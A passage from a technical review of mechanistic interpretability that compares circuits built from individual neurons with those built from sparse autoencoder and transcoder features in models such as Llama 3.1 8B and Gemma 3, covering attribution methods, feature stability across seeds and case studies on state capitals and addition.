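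RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one backward pass. Jafari and colleagues published it in 2025, and Arora and colleagues developed it at about the same time. The method runs the model normally, then treats parts of its nonlinear steps as constants when it computes the gradients. Normalisation becomes division by a fixed number, and attention moves information according to a fixed pattern. SiLU becomes $g$ times a fixed number, $\sigma(g)=1/(1+e^{-g})$. The score is then

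$$\text{RelP}(v) = \Delta v\cdot\frac{\partial m_{\text{frozen}}}{\partial v}.$$

Gated MLPs need one more correction because, even with $\sigma(g)$ held fixed, they multiply $g$ by $u$. If $g=4$ and $u=3$, then $\sigma(g)=0.982$ and the activation is 11.8. The gradient with respect to $g$ is $0.982\times3$, and multiplying it by $g$ attributes the full 11.8 to $g$. The same calculation attributes 11.8 to $u$, so the contributions add up to twice the activation. The half rule corrects the total by halving the gradient at each such product. Without it, the attribution for a path through ten gated MLPs would be $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times too large, and the ranking would favour neurons at the start of long paths.

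Arora and colleagues use RelP only to choose the units. They then test the circuit in the original model, with all its nonlinearities intact, so RelP's approximation can't make an unfaithful circuit look faithful.

With this ranking, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons at each token position, more than 2,000 times as many. RelP only slightly improved circuits made from the SAE features of MLP outputs, so neuron circuits caught up with them.

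So part of the original gap came from the selection method. A reported circuit size depends on the method used to find the circuit, and a smaller circuit may exist, so a better ranking for SAE features could reopen the gap. RelP also isn't the best choice for every kind of unit. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where the units are whole attention heads and MLPs, its average error was 0.08, the same as an ordinary gradient method's.

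Many behaviours have no natural partner sentence, so Arora and colleagues also ranked units by comparing their activations with zero. Neuron circuits were then considerably smaller than the alternatives, whether they ablated units by setting them to their averages or to zero. This is evidence that the neurons' success doesn't depend on matched pairs, although the sentences still came from the same four templates.

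### Connections between neurons

A list of neurons doesn't show how they affect one another. To find the connections, Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, which gives up to 500,000 possible connections per sentence. A connection's strength is the share of the later neuron's activation that comes from the earlier neuron, multiplied by the later neuron's contribution to the answer. If the later neuron has an activation of 10, 4 of which comes from the earlier neuron, and contributes 2 points to the answer's lead, the connection's strength is 0.8.

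Keeping the strongest connections according to RelP gave more faithful circuits than keeping the strongest according to IG. The best version counted only direct effects, not those that pass through other neurons. It reached a faithfulness of more than 80% with about 100,000 connections, which is a small part of the model but far too many for anyone to read. Arora and colleagues ran this test only on neurons, so it doesn't show whether feature circuits need more or fewer connections.

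A small circuit can also be hard to interpret. In a 500-node circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", many middle-layer neurons track whether the subject is plural, and very late neurons at the last word help select the verb. But one of the highest-ranked neurons responds to English plural subjects with negative activations, and mainly to Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to" with positive ones. The automatic label for its negative activations covers only references to objects or concepts, so a reader relying on that label would miss the neuron's connection with grammar.

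All four forms of the benchmark test the same grammatical choice, so 200 neurons may be a poor guide to the number needed for a medical question or a long piece of code. The paper's case studies, including one on the capital of the state containing Dallas, test the roles of selected neurons but don't compare the sizes of neuron and feature circuits.

In the case studies, Arora and colleagues excluded 12 neurons by hand because they were always active and appeared in circuits for every dataset. A neuron whose activation hardly varies can't explain why the model answers two prompts differently, so excluding them is reasonable for a diagram of one task. But they had passed the threshold for inclusion, so a complete account of how the model reaches an answer would probably need to include them.

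### Replacing every MLP

A replacement model has to preserve the original model's predictions on any text, whereas the agreement circuits have to preserve only the choice between two verbs. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder to build a replacement for an 18-layer model, and its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy predictions didn't inflate the result. In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 Small reached 59% token accuracy with an average of 79 active features.

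Reconstruction error is a serious problem here because it accumulates. An error in one layer changes the input to the next layer's transcoder, which was trained only on the original model's activations. Each later transcoder therefore receives inputs less like its training data.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues calculate the error at each layer and token, which is the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction, and add it back as a constant. They also hold the attention patterns and normalisation fixed. The result, called a local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt.

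The added constants become error nodes in the diagram. These nodes have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so a path traced back from the answer stops at any error node it reaches. If error nodes contribute 3 of the 4 points by which the right answer leads, the diagram explains only a quarter of that lead, even though the local replacement model reproduces the output perfectly.

A circuit can also reproduce a model's output without reproducing its mechanism. Goodfire examined how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier research had found neurons that suppress years before the start year and promote later ones. Some of the most influential transcoder features promoted late years almost regardless of the start year, so one of them would promote 1762 even for a war that began in 1790. Goodfire chose the features using one prompt and measured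 each in isolation, which may explain part of the difference.

A sparse replacement made of neurons has to discard most of them. When Ameisen and colleagues set activations below a threshold to zero, the remaining neurons did worse than transcoders on both reconstruction and prediction. The paper still describes neurons as a usable alternative for the rest of its method. Arora and colleagues object that thresholding was the paper's only test of neurons. It did not trace circuits through neurons with the same gradient-based method, which would have shown how much the transcoder adds.

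### One trained linear map

Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same weakness when they kept only the strongest neurons in Gemma 3 4B. The predictions changed a great deal, and the FVU was above 1, worse than always guessing the average output. The likely reason is a normalisation step that Gemma 3 applies after each MLP, so they trained a correction for each layer:

$$\hat y = W_{\text{recon}}\,y + b,$$

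where $y$ is the MLP output computed from the top-$k$ neurons alone. The matrix starts as the identity, which changes nothing, and training adjusts it to reduce both FVU and the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. In Gemma 3 4B it has about 6.6 million entries per layer, compared with about 1.3 billion weights in a transcoder with 262,000 features.

With this correction, neurons had a lower KL than transcoders across models, though the neurons' FVU remained substantially higher. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that part of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour.

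The KL result is less one-sided than it sounds. Training optimised the neurons' correction for KL directly, while the public transcoders apparently received no such tuning before the comparison. A short training run on KL might improve them too. The correction also changes the unit. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and writing vector $w_i$, the corrected output is

$$\hat y = b + \sum_{i\in\text{top }k} a_i\,(W_{\text{recon}}\,w_i).$$

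Each neuron still activates on the same tokens but now writes in a different direction, so the replacement is no longer a subset of the model's own parts. Using only the model's own parts was one of the main reasons to prefer neurons. Still, the result is good evidence that the few dozen strongest activations per layer contain most of the information needed for the model's predictions.

Another correction adds a trained linear shortcut from the layer's input to its output, which lowers the FVU but doesn't improve KL. According to the paper's main text, this closes some of the gap with transcoders, but in the appendix the corrected FVU is below theirs. The shortcut is a dense matrix with no sparse units to label, so the lower FVU doesn't make the circuit easier to explain.

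### Why the measures disagree

A third test favoured dictionaries. Shabalin and Piotrowski built attribution graphs, which are circuit diagrams for single prompts, from neurons and from transcoders. They compared the graphs on 30 prompts using the replacement score, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced. This score is the share of influence from the prompt to the answer that passes through labelled units instead of error nodes. Google's Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than neurons at 10 to 100 active units per token, the range most useful in practice. Transcoders trained with top-$k$ selection did not, so the advantage depends on the dictionary's training method.

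FVU and KL can rank two stand-ins differently. Suppose a layer's output has a component of 10 in a direction that later layers ignore, and a component of 1 in the direction that decides between "is" and "are". A stand-in that outputs 10 and 0 misses only about 1% of the squared length, but it loses the component that decides the verb. A stand-in that outputs 5 and 1 misses about 25% but keeps that component. Transcoder training usually minimises squared error, which favours the first stand-in. FVU is therefore the right measure for accounting for everything a layer writes, and KL is the right measure for finding a substitute that makes the same predictions.

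The replacement score can differ from KL because it counts the influence of errors along the way, while KL depends only on the final predictions. If an error in layer 10 raises the model's score for "are" by 3 points and an error in layer 11 lowers it by 3, the prediction stays the same, but both errors reduce the replacement score because the attribution graph can't explain their influence. The attribution graphs also appear to use neurons without the trained linear map, so the KL test and the replacement score may have measured different versions of the neurons.

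Faithfulness on the agreement task can be high even when all three of these measures are poor. A circuit of 200 neurons may preserve the difference between "has" and "have" while losing almost everything else the model represents about the sentence. Faithfulness is therefore the right test of an explanation for one behaviour, but weak evidence that the same units could replace the model.

The replacement score is probably the most relevant measure for tracing a single prompt, and it gives the better transcoders a real advantage when the graph has to stay small. A neuron graph with a lower score can still be useful. In Gemma 3 27B, Shabalin and Piotrowski used one to find 41 neurons related to distress and apology. Reversing and strengthening those neurons' outputs cut the share of conversations with high distress ratings from 66% to 31%, without changing the scores on two general benchmarks.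 Adding neurons to a graph makes it larger but eventually brings the replacement score to 1, whereas a finished transcoder has no more features to explain its remaining error.

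## Do learned features match the model's own computation?

Training rewards a transcoder for predicting an MLP's output with few active features, whether or not it computes that output in the same way as the MLP. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, calls a replacement for part of a model mechanistically faithful if it uses the same mechanism as that part. A transcoder that uses a different mechanism can mislead even if its predictions are accurate and every feature is easy to interpret.

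Olah's example is a layer that outputs the absolute value of each input, using two ReLU neurons per input. A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs recovered these neurons almost exactly. Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, account for 5% of the training data. A transcoder trained on this data learned an extra feature that responds to $p$ as a whole and outputs $p$, although the layer has no such neuron.

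The sparsity penalty explains why, as it does for absorption, because one feature that writes all three outputs incurs a smaller penalty than three separate features. Real text contains many repeated passages, such as software licences, so the same thing could happen in a language model. The experiment is preliminary and can't show how often real transcoders learn features that don't match the model's own computation.

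### Features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder features that have a counterpart in the MLP. Each half of a sign-split neuron has one reading direction and one writing direction, so they could compare it directly with a feature that reads along $e_f$ and writes $d_f$. Shabalin and Piotrowski call $f$ a neuron feature if, for one neuron and one choice of sign,

$$\cos(e_f,\ w_{\text{gate}} \pm w_{\text{up}}) > \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(d_f,\ \pm w_{\text{down}}) > \tau,$$

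with $\tau$ at 0.6 or 0.7. Chance can't produce such matches. In the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 3 4B, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, and the best match among 20,480 random directions is only about 0.09. In most of the 13 public transcoders they examined, the matching features also form a separate cluster. But a cosine of 0.6 leaves 64% of a direction's squared length unexplained, so "copy" is a loose description of the weaker matches.

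Neuron features are a minority of every dictionary, but they are active far more often than other features. The table gives their share in the Gemma Scope transcoders, both in a single layer two thirds of the way through the model (threshold 0.6) and averaged over the later half of the layers (threshold 0.7).

| Model | Dictionary, one layer, 0.6 | Activations, one layer, 0.6 | Dictionary, later half, 0.7 | Activations, later half, 0.7 |
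|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 3.6% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 7.2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 10.7% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 17.7% | 55% |

In the 4B model, 8.9% of the features supply 63.8% of the activations, so these features are active, on average, about 18 times as often as the others. The headline figure of 82.8% depends on the layer and the threshold, and falls to 55% under the stricter measure. By that measure, neuron features supply 14% to 59% of the later-half activations across the 13 transcoders, and more than half in seven of them.

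The dictionary share rises with model size mainly because larger models have more neurons to copy, while the dictionaries stay at about 262,000 features. In the 27B model, though, the transcoder has about 97,000 neuron features for the layer's 43,008 sign-split neuron halves, so the average half has more than two such features. In the 4B model, a typical neuron feature is active about a third as often as its neuron ranks among the layer's strongest. A neuron feature can therefore be more selective than the neuron it resembles, which a defender of dictionaries could count as an improvement.

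Neuron features are rare in the earliest layers. In Gemma 3 4B they account for almost none of the activations there, but over half by the middle of the model. In circuit diagrams for single prompts, neuron features likewise make up at most a third of the nodes in the first third of the layers and about 40% or more in the last third. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' evidence that early layers spread two-word phrases over several neurons.

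Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether neuron features also serve the same function as neurons by studying addition in Llama 3.1 8B, which earlier research had traced to 28 neurons in one layer. Zeroing those neurons cuts accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. In a public transcoder for that layer, 87 features write into the same small subspace, and removing their contributions cuts accuracy to 30.6%. Of these features, 63 write in nearly the same direction as one of the neurons. Removing only those 63 leaves accuracy at 75.2%, so the other 24 must matter once the 63 are gone. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider the 24 artifacts of incomplete training because removing them alone has no noticeable effect, but the 75.2% result casts doubt on that interpretation.

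### Why an earlier comparison found so few matches

Ye and colleagues had found much less overlap between features and neurons. In a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, they compared the output direction of each transcoder feature with those of the layer's neurons. The cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neuron was below 0.3 for 66% of the features and above 0.9 for only 3.2%.

The two results are compatible. About 31% of the features fall between 0.3 and 0.9, a range that contains both of Shabalin and Piotrowski's thresholds. The layer is also halfway through the model, before the depth at which neuron features are most common. Finally, Ye and colleagues count each dictionary feature once, regardless of how often it is active. If their 3.2% were active 18 times as often as the rest, as in the Gemma 3 4B example, they would account for 37% of the activations.

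Ye and colleagues' formula takes the highest signed cosine, so as written it misses a feature that copies the negative half of a gated neuron, because that feature's cosine with $w_{\text{down}}$ is close to −1. Comparing only writing directions tends instead to count too many matches, because one direction is easier to match than two.

The unaligned features aren't obviously worse than the aligned ones. In hand-labelled samples, Ye and colleagues judged that 14 unaligned transcoder features represented a broader concept, compared with 16 aligned features and 8 unaligned neurons. They suggest that the transcoder may have broken mixed neurons down into simpler parts, or that it may have introduced concepts that the MLP doesn't use. Their data can't show which explanation is right, but Shabalin and Piotrowski ran three tests that might.

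### Comparing slopes

Two functions can give the same output at a point and still respond differently when the input changes. The Jacobian of a layer is the matrix of these responses, in which each entry is the rate at which one output coordinate changes with one input coordinate. For a transcoder it is a sum over the active features:

$$J_{\text{TC}}(x) = \sum_{f\ \text{active}} d_f\, e_f^{\top}.$$

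The test detects the invented feature in Olah's absolute-value layer. At $p$, each of the layer's first three outputs depends only on its own input, so the relevant part of the Jacobian is the identity matrix. With the invented feature, each of these outputs depends equally on all three inputs, so the same part of the Jacobian is a matrix of equal numbers. The outputs agree, but the cosine similarity between the two matrices is only $1/\sqrt3 \approx 0.58$. When Olah added a penalty for mismatched Jacobians to the training loss, the invented feature disappeared.

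In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. Neuron features alone gave the same similarity, while all the other features together gave about 0.05. The pattern was similar in later layers of the other Gemma Scope transcoders. Keeping the same number of the MLP's own neurons gave a similarity 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the full transcoder did.

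This is good evidence that most non-neuron features do not describe how the layer responds to small changes. But neuron features, with a similarity of 0.3, don't describe this response well either. Even with the best possible scaling, a matrix with that similarity accounts for only 9% of the squared size of the MLP's Jacobian.

A defender of dictionaries can object that slopes are the wrong thing to compare. Suppose two neurons compute $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x-1)$, which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the output is 1 and the slope is 0, because the two neurons' slopes cancel. A single feature that computes $0.5\,\text{ReLU}(x)$ also outputs 1 at $x=2$, but its slope is 0.5. If the real inputs are nearly always close to 0 or 2, this feature is a fair summary of what the pair does, but it fails the Jacobian test.

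Olah gives another reason not to expect a perfect match. If a concept is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other concepts, the Jacobian should contain one large component for that concept and nine smaller ones for the neurons' other roles. A faithful feature would match only the large one. This would explain a score below 1 but not one near zero, since features that captured the large components should still add noticeably to the total. The flat-response objection could explain a score near zero. Making changes of realistic size to the layer's input and comparing the outputs would test this, but Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they tested only small changes.

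### Training the same dictionary twice

If a feature reflects something in the model, a second training run should produce it again. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in the random seed. Each transcoder keeps the 64 most active features on each token. A feature counted as shared if its reading and writing directions both had a cosine above 0.7 with those of a feature in the other run.

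| Dictionary size | Shared | Neuron features | Both | Shared but not neuron features | Activations from shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 2,200 | 29.6% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 | 3,400 | 24.9% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 5,400 | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 7,800 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 11,500 | 13.7% |

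They conclude that most shared features are neuron features, and that wider dictionaries add few stable features. The first conclusion holds for the smaller dictionaries. In the smallest, about 94% of neuron features recur, compared with about 9% of other features, and neuron features make up 78% of all recurring features.

That share falls to 48% in the largest dictionary. Stable features that are not neuron features grow from about 2,200 to 11,500. The total number of stable features looks nearly flat between dictionaries of 256,000 and 1 million features, partly because the number of stable neuron features falls while the number of other stable features rises. The largest dictionary has not simply found the neurons again, because fewer than half of its 22,000 stable features are neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that 22,000 is comparable to the number of sign-split halves in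 the layer, 20,480, but this similarity is a coincidence.

The fivefold increase is also small next to the dictionary's roughly 32-fold growth, so the share of non-neuron features that recur fell from about 9% to about 1%. The recurring features' share of all activations fell from 6.3% to 3.2%, so the newly found ones mostly activate rarely. Some may not represent distinct concepts, because if two runs each cover a curved surface with enough features, some features from one run will lie close to some from the other.

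The training method matters more than width. Shabalin and Piotrowski's appendix describes a transcoder with about 262,000 features that uses JumpReLU, the same nonlinearity as the Gemma Scope transcoders. It had 13,000 neuron features and 67,000 stable ones. Judging by the paper's overlap score, nearly all the neuron features were stable, so about 54,000 stable features do not match a neuron. The claim that neuron features make up most of the stable structure is therefore false for this kind of transcoder, although they supply a larger share of its activations than in the top-$k$ versions. Shabalin and Piotrowski leave explaining the 54,000 features to future work, but these features may be the paper's best evidence that transcoders find something beyond neurons.

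However, stability can't establish whether a feature is real. Every run in Olah's experiment trains on the same repeated input and benefits from memorising it, so an invented feature could easily recur across runs. Any pattern in the training text could also make an invented feature recur, as could the individual words that make SAEs on random networks look interpretable.

### Do unstable features still mean something?

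SAEs also learn different features when trained from different random seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the MLP outputs of one layer of Pythia 160M. With about 32,000 features, 42% matched between seeds. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, 30% matched. Across nine runs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each run appeared in none of the other eight. SAEs with ReLU and the usual sparsity penalty shared more features across seeds than those with top-$k$ selection, even at similar sparsity.

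Features that appear in only one run can be easy to describe. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The judge model scored 0.865 when classifying passages from the feature's description, but the most similar feature in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. Shared features scored higher on average. Paulo and Belrose conclude that any one dictionary misses many interpretable features and is best seen as one useful way to divide up the activations.

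A defender of dictionaries can make the same argument for unstable transcoder features. A feature for country names in legal citations represents a concept that exists in text, and finding it in one run is more informative than never finding it. But to show that the model uses this concept, a researcher needs to change the feature and observe a specific effect on the output.

The match rate also depends on how long training lasts. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) counted an SAE feature as matched if its writing direction had a cosine above 0.9 with that of a feature from another seed. The share of matched features rose during training to about 20% after 200 million activations. Almost none matched when the SAEs were trained repeatedly on only 12,288 activations. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement with longer training, and their Pythia SAEs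 were trained on 8 billion tokens. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained their top-$k$ transcoders on about 490 million, so some of their features may be unstable just because training was too short.

### Directions left over from the start

Shabalin and Piotrowski's third test supports the same conclusion. A transcoder's reading directions start out random, and training is supposed to turn them towards something useful. In a top-$k$ transcoder with 262,000 features, the final reading directions of neuron features were almost at right angles to their starting directions. For the other features, the median cosine between the starting and final directions was 0.48. Many had a cosine above 0.8, which means that much of their final direction came from the random initialisation.

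Neuron features are active more often, so they receive more training, but Shabalin and Piotrowski report that this doesn't fully account for the difference. The result depends on the training method. In a JumpReLU transcoder that started from directions of the same length, most features that were ever active, including non-neuron features, turned far from their starting directions. Only features that were never active stayed close to their random starting directions.

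They present the three tests as independent evidence, but the initialisation test partly explains the seed test. Suppose two runs learn exactly the same new direction for a feature, and each final reading direction also keeps a component $\alpha$ along its own random start. In thousands of dimensions, the two starts are nearly at right angles to each other and to the learned direction. The cosine between the final directions is then

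$$\cos(e_A, e_B) \approx 1 - \alpha^2.$$

If $\alpha = 0.8$, the cosine is 0.36, and the pair fails the seed test even though both runs learned the same thing. To pass the threshold of 0.7, $\alpha$ has to be below about 0.55. Many non-neuron features in the top-$k$ transcoder have a higher $\alpha$ than that, so the seed test can't distinguish whether they are artifacts of training or features that were only partly learned.

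Leftover directions can also create false agreement between dictionaries. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so some of the similarity between dictionaries for neighbouring layers may come from the shared seed.

### Starting from the neurons

If features tend to stay near their starting directions, a researcher can choose better ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski set each reading direction to that of a randomly chosen sign-split neuron, added a little noise, set the writing directions to zero and trained as usual. In a transcoder with about 256,000 features, 92% of features then had a reading direction with a cosine similarity above 0.5 to a neuron's, up from 11%. For writing directions, the share rose from 12% to 93%. Training also reached the same loss faster, and fewer features were inactive.

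Features that start near random directions also stay close to them, so the 92% does not show that neurons are the right directions. A cosine of 0.5 is also a lenient standard. When Shabalin and Piotrowski required a cosine above 0.6 for both directions, in a version with 32 active features per token, 69% of the features did not qualify as neuron features.

The choice of starting point had little effect on the fit. With 32 active features, starting from neurons raised the FVU from 0.195 to 0.209, lowered the KL divergence from 1.29 to 1.16 and raised the Jacobian similarity from 0.225 to 0.238. Two dictionaries with very different reading directions therefore approximate the layer about equally well. Training data and a sparsity target evidently do not fully determine the features, so a researcher who treats one dictionary as a list of the layer's real parts will mistake some effects of the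 starting point for properties of the layer.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also ran an experiment in which the right answer was known. They trained a new gated MLP to imitate a Gemma 3 4B layer of the same form and width. It explained 97.7% of the variance in the layer's output but contained close copies of only 72.6% of that layer's neurons. When they halved the new MLP's width, the share of copied neurons fell to 28.2%. At an eighth of the original width, the share was 0.9%, although the MLP still explained about 85% of the variance.

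This experiment supports both sides. It confirms that a network can imitate a layer well without having the same parts, which is the main worry about transcoders. But the new network missed more than a quarter of the neurons even though it had enough units to match them all, so imitation training can fail to find units that certainly exist. If the layer also computes with combinations of neurons, a transcoder could miss or distort those for the same reason.

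One layer of the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, so a transcoder with 262,144 features has almost exactly one feature for each sign-split half of a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained such a transcoder, and its features matched only 25.6% of the neurons, or 44.0% when they initialized it from neuron directions. They see little point in training a transcoder unless it is much wider than the layer it imitates.

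### Cross-layer transcoders can skip a step

A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom to depart from the model's mechanism, because one feature can write to many later layers. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a two-layer network by hand to see what such a transcoder does with a genuine two-step computation. The network takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. Four neurons in the first layer detect the possible differences. For example, $\text{ReLU}(a-b-1)$ is 1 if $a=1$ and $b=-1$, and 0 otherwise. One neuron in the second layer combines the results:

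$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1),$$

where $e$ to $h$ are the outputs of the first four neurons.

The trained cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without using any features in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table for combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly. In the real network, though, the answer disappears if the second layer can't read the first layer's results. Ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, kept both steps.

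Lange and colleagues trace the shortcut to the sparsity penalty. In the usual version, the penalty on a feature grows with the length of all its writing directions joined into one vector. A feature that writes a vector of length one to each of four layers has a combined length of $\sqrt4 = 2$, while four separate features of the same strength have lengths that add up to 4. In a top-$k$ version, the extra writing directions add no penalty. The penalty therefore favours doing as much as possible in early layers, even where the model itself works step by step.

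Real models show signs of this. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers across layers. In circuits for Gemma 2 2B, almost all the influence on the answer came from features in the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder, but with separate transcoders it was spread evenly across layers.

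The two kinds of transcoder can also lead a researcher to different conclusions about the same prompt. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT software licence and predicts "sell" at the right point in the licence's list of permitted actions. With separate transcoders, Lange and colleagues found features that respond to lists of present-tense verbs in general. Steering these features changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer transcoder had no matching features, and its circuit looked like pure memorisation.

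The steering result makes the first account more convincing, since a lookup table for one licence wouldn't explain an effect on an invented licence. But nobody knows the true circuit, and Lange and colleagues accept that the intermediate step may be an artefact of the separate transcoders. The toy network also suits a lookup table because it has only 16 possible inputs. A reader of the online version suggested testing inputs other than 1 and −1, where the shortcut would probably give the wrong answer.

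Shabalin and Piotrowski also report that, in two public cross-layer transcoders, features that write more to later layers resemble neurons less, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They treat this as a preliminary sign of unfaithfulness. However, a faithful cross-layer transcoder should also produce this pattern, because a feature that merges the work of several layers would not closely match any single neuron.

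### SAEs on the residual stream

Most of this evidence concerns transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained two SAEs with different seeds on the MLP outputs of one layer. Only 4.8% of the features appeared in both, and 76% of those resembled a neuron's writing direction. They did not test SAEs on the residual stream, where Templeton and colleagues found features such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

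Their method can't be applied unchanged to SAEs trained on the residual stream. A feature there can represent something real without matching any neuron, and the Jacobian test is irrelevant because an SAE doesn't imitate a layer's computation. Only the test of whether features recur still applies.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different seed. On average, a feature had a counterpart in about 75% of the other runs. This rate is much higher than in the transcoder experiments, but the paper compared only the features' writing directions, which is a less strict test. Most features recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

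Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable features. The ratio was chosen to allow for the unstable features being active less often. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned fragments of words 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features. So in this setting, the features a researcher would most want to rely on are mostly the ones a second run would find.

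Gerasimov and colleagues also argue that unstable features are not random. Suppose a model uses a three-dimensional subspace of its activation space. One run may learn three perpendicular directions in it, while another learns a direction equally close to all three, with a cosine of only 0.58 to each. The features don't match, but they lie in the same subspace. In the paper's SAEs, the directions of unstable features occupied similar subspaces in different runs. These subspaces are large, however, with an effective size of roughly 450 to 500 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so finding similar subspaces is a much weaker result than finding the same features.

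Even a stable dictionary may be specific to the text it was trained on. Dorrell checked real SAEs against the mathematical conditions that an optimal dictionary must satisfy. The SAEs met these conditions on their training data, but on other data they failed more often the more it differed from the training data.

Researchers can filter out features that depend on the random seed. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, removed duplicates, and built new SAEs from those most likely to recur. After brief further training, the new SAEs explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones and performed similarly on Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark. Some of the chosen features became less stable during this training, which suggests that the less reproducible directions also help with reconstruction.

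## What each unit reveals and hides

Reproducible units are useful only if they help explain something the model does. Researchers have studied a few behaviours with both neurons and dictionary features, so we can compare what they learned from each.

### State capitals

A model can name the capital of the state containing Dallas in two steps, first identifying the state as Texas and then retrieving its capital, Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced these steps through the features of a cross-layer transcoder. To see whether neurons would give similar results, Arora and colleagues wrote 50 questions of this kind and traced the answers in a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

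For the Dallas question, the researchers' gradient-based ranking, RelP, scored 257 neurons above the threshold. They picked 23 of these by hand because the neurons' automatic descriptions were particularly meaningful. The 23 neurons fall into six groups that match the categories in the transcoder circuit. Four groups are for capitals, states, Dallas and Texas, and the other two push the model towards naming a capital and towards "Austin".

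Arora and colleagues then multiplied each group's activations by its own constant between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top prediction for every group except the one for states. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of some other state, as expected if those neurons represent the intermediate answer. Scaling the activation of a single neuron in the "name a capital" group between zero and twice its normal value could also switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", on most of the 50 questions.

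The match between the two circuits is weaker evidence than it looks, because Arora and colleagues knew the categories in advance and chose neurons with sensible labels. The diagram leaves out the other 234 neurons that passed the threshold. The steering results are better evidence, as is the team's later automatic pipeline, which found a "Dallas Texas" group without anyone choosing the neurons.

Individual neurons in this circuit are also less specific than the groups. One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and the other responds to various places in Texas. One of the three neurons in the "Austin" group has a label about words ending in "un". Nobody could tell from any one of these neurons that the question is about Dallas or that the answer is Austin.

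Dictionary features can be much more specific than neurons. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They switched off each active SAE feature in turn and measured how much this weakened the answer, "Sacramento". The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When they asked about the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, the features for Bryant and the Lakers had the largest effects, while those for California and Los Angeles had little effect.

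Finding the relevant features in this example also took a search. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California feature was the 97th, so a list of the most active features would not have shown the chain of reasoning. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the same method found only features related to the input or the output, perhaps because the intermediate steps happened before or after the one layer that their dictionary covers.

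### Addition

For addition, neurons give the clearer account. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February, although it arranges the months in a circle and could in principle answer by moving six steps around it.

The best evidence for this comes from moving activations between prompts. Feucht and colleagues searched for a small subspace of the residual stream that contains the result after layer 18. When they copied its contents from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the total from the months question more than 60% of the time and never named a month. "Six months after August" produced 14, or sometimes 114, perhaps because questions about months never require a hundreds digit. They could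 not reliably find a circle of months at the position where the model gives its answer until layers 22 to 25, after the addition was complete. In this model, the circle seems to represent the month in the question and later the month in the answer, but the model does not use it to add.

The addition depends on 28 of the 14,336 neurons in layer 18. Feucht and colleagues selected them by how much of each neuron's writing direction $w_i$ lies in the subspace for sums:

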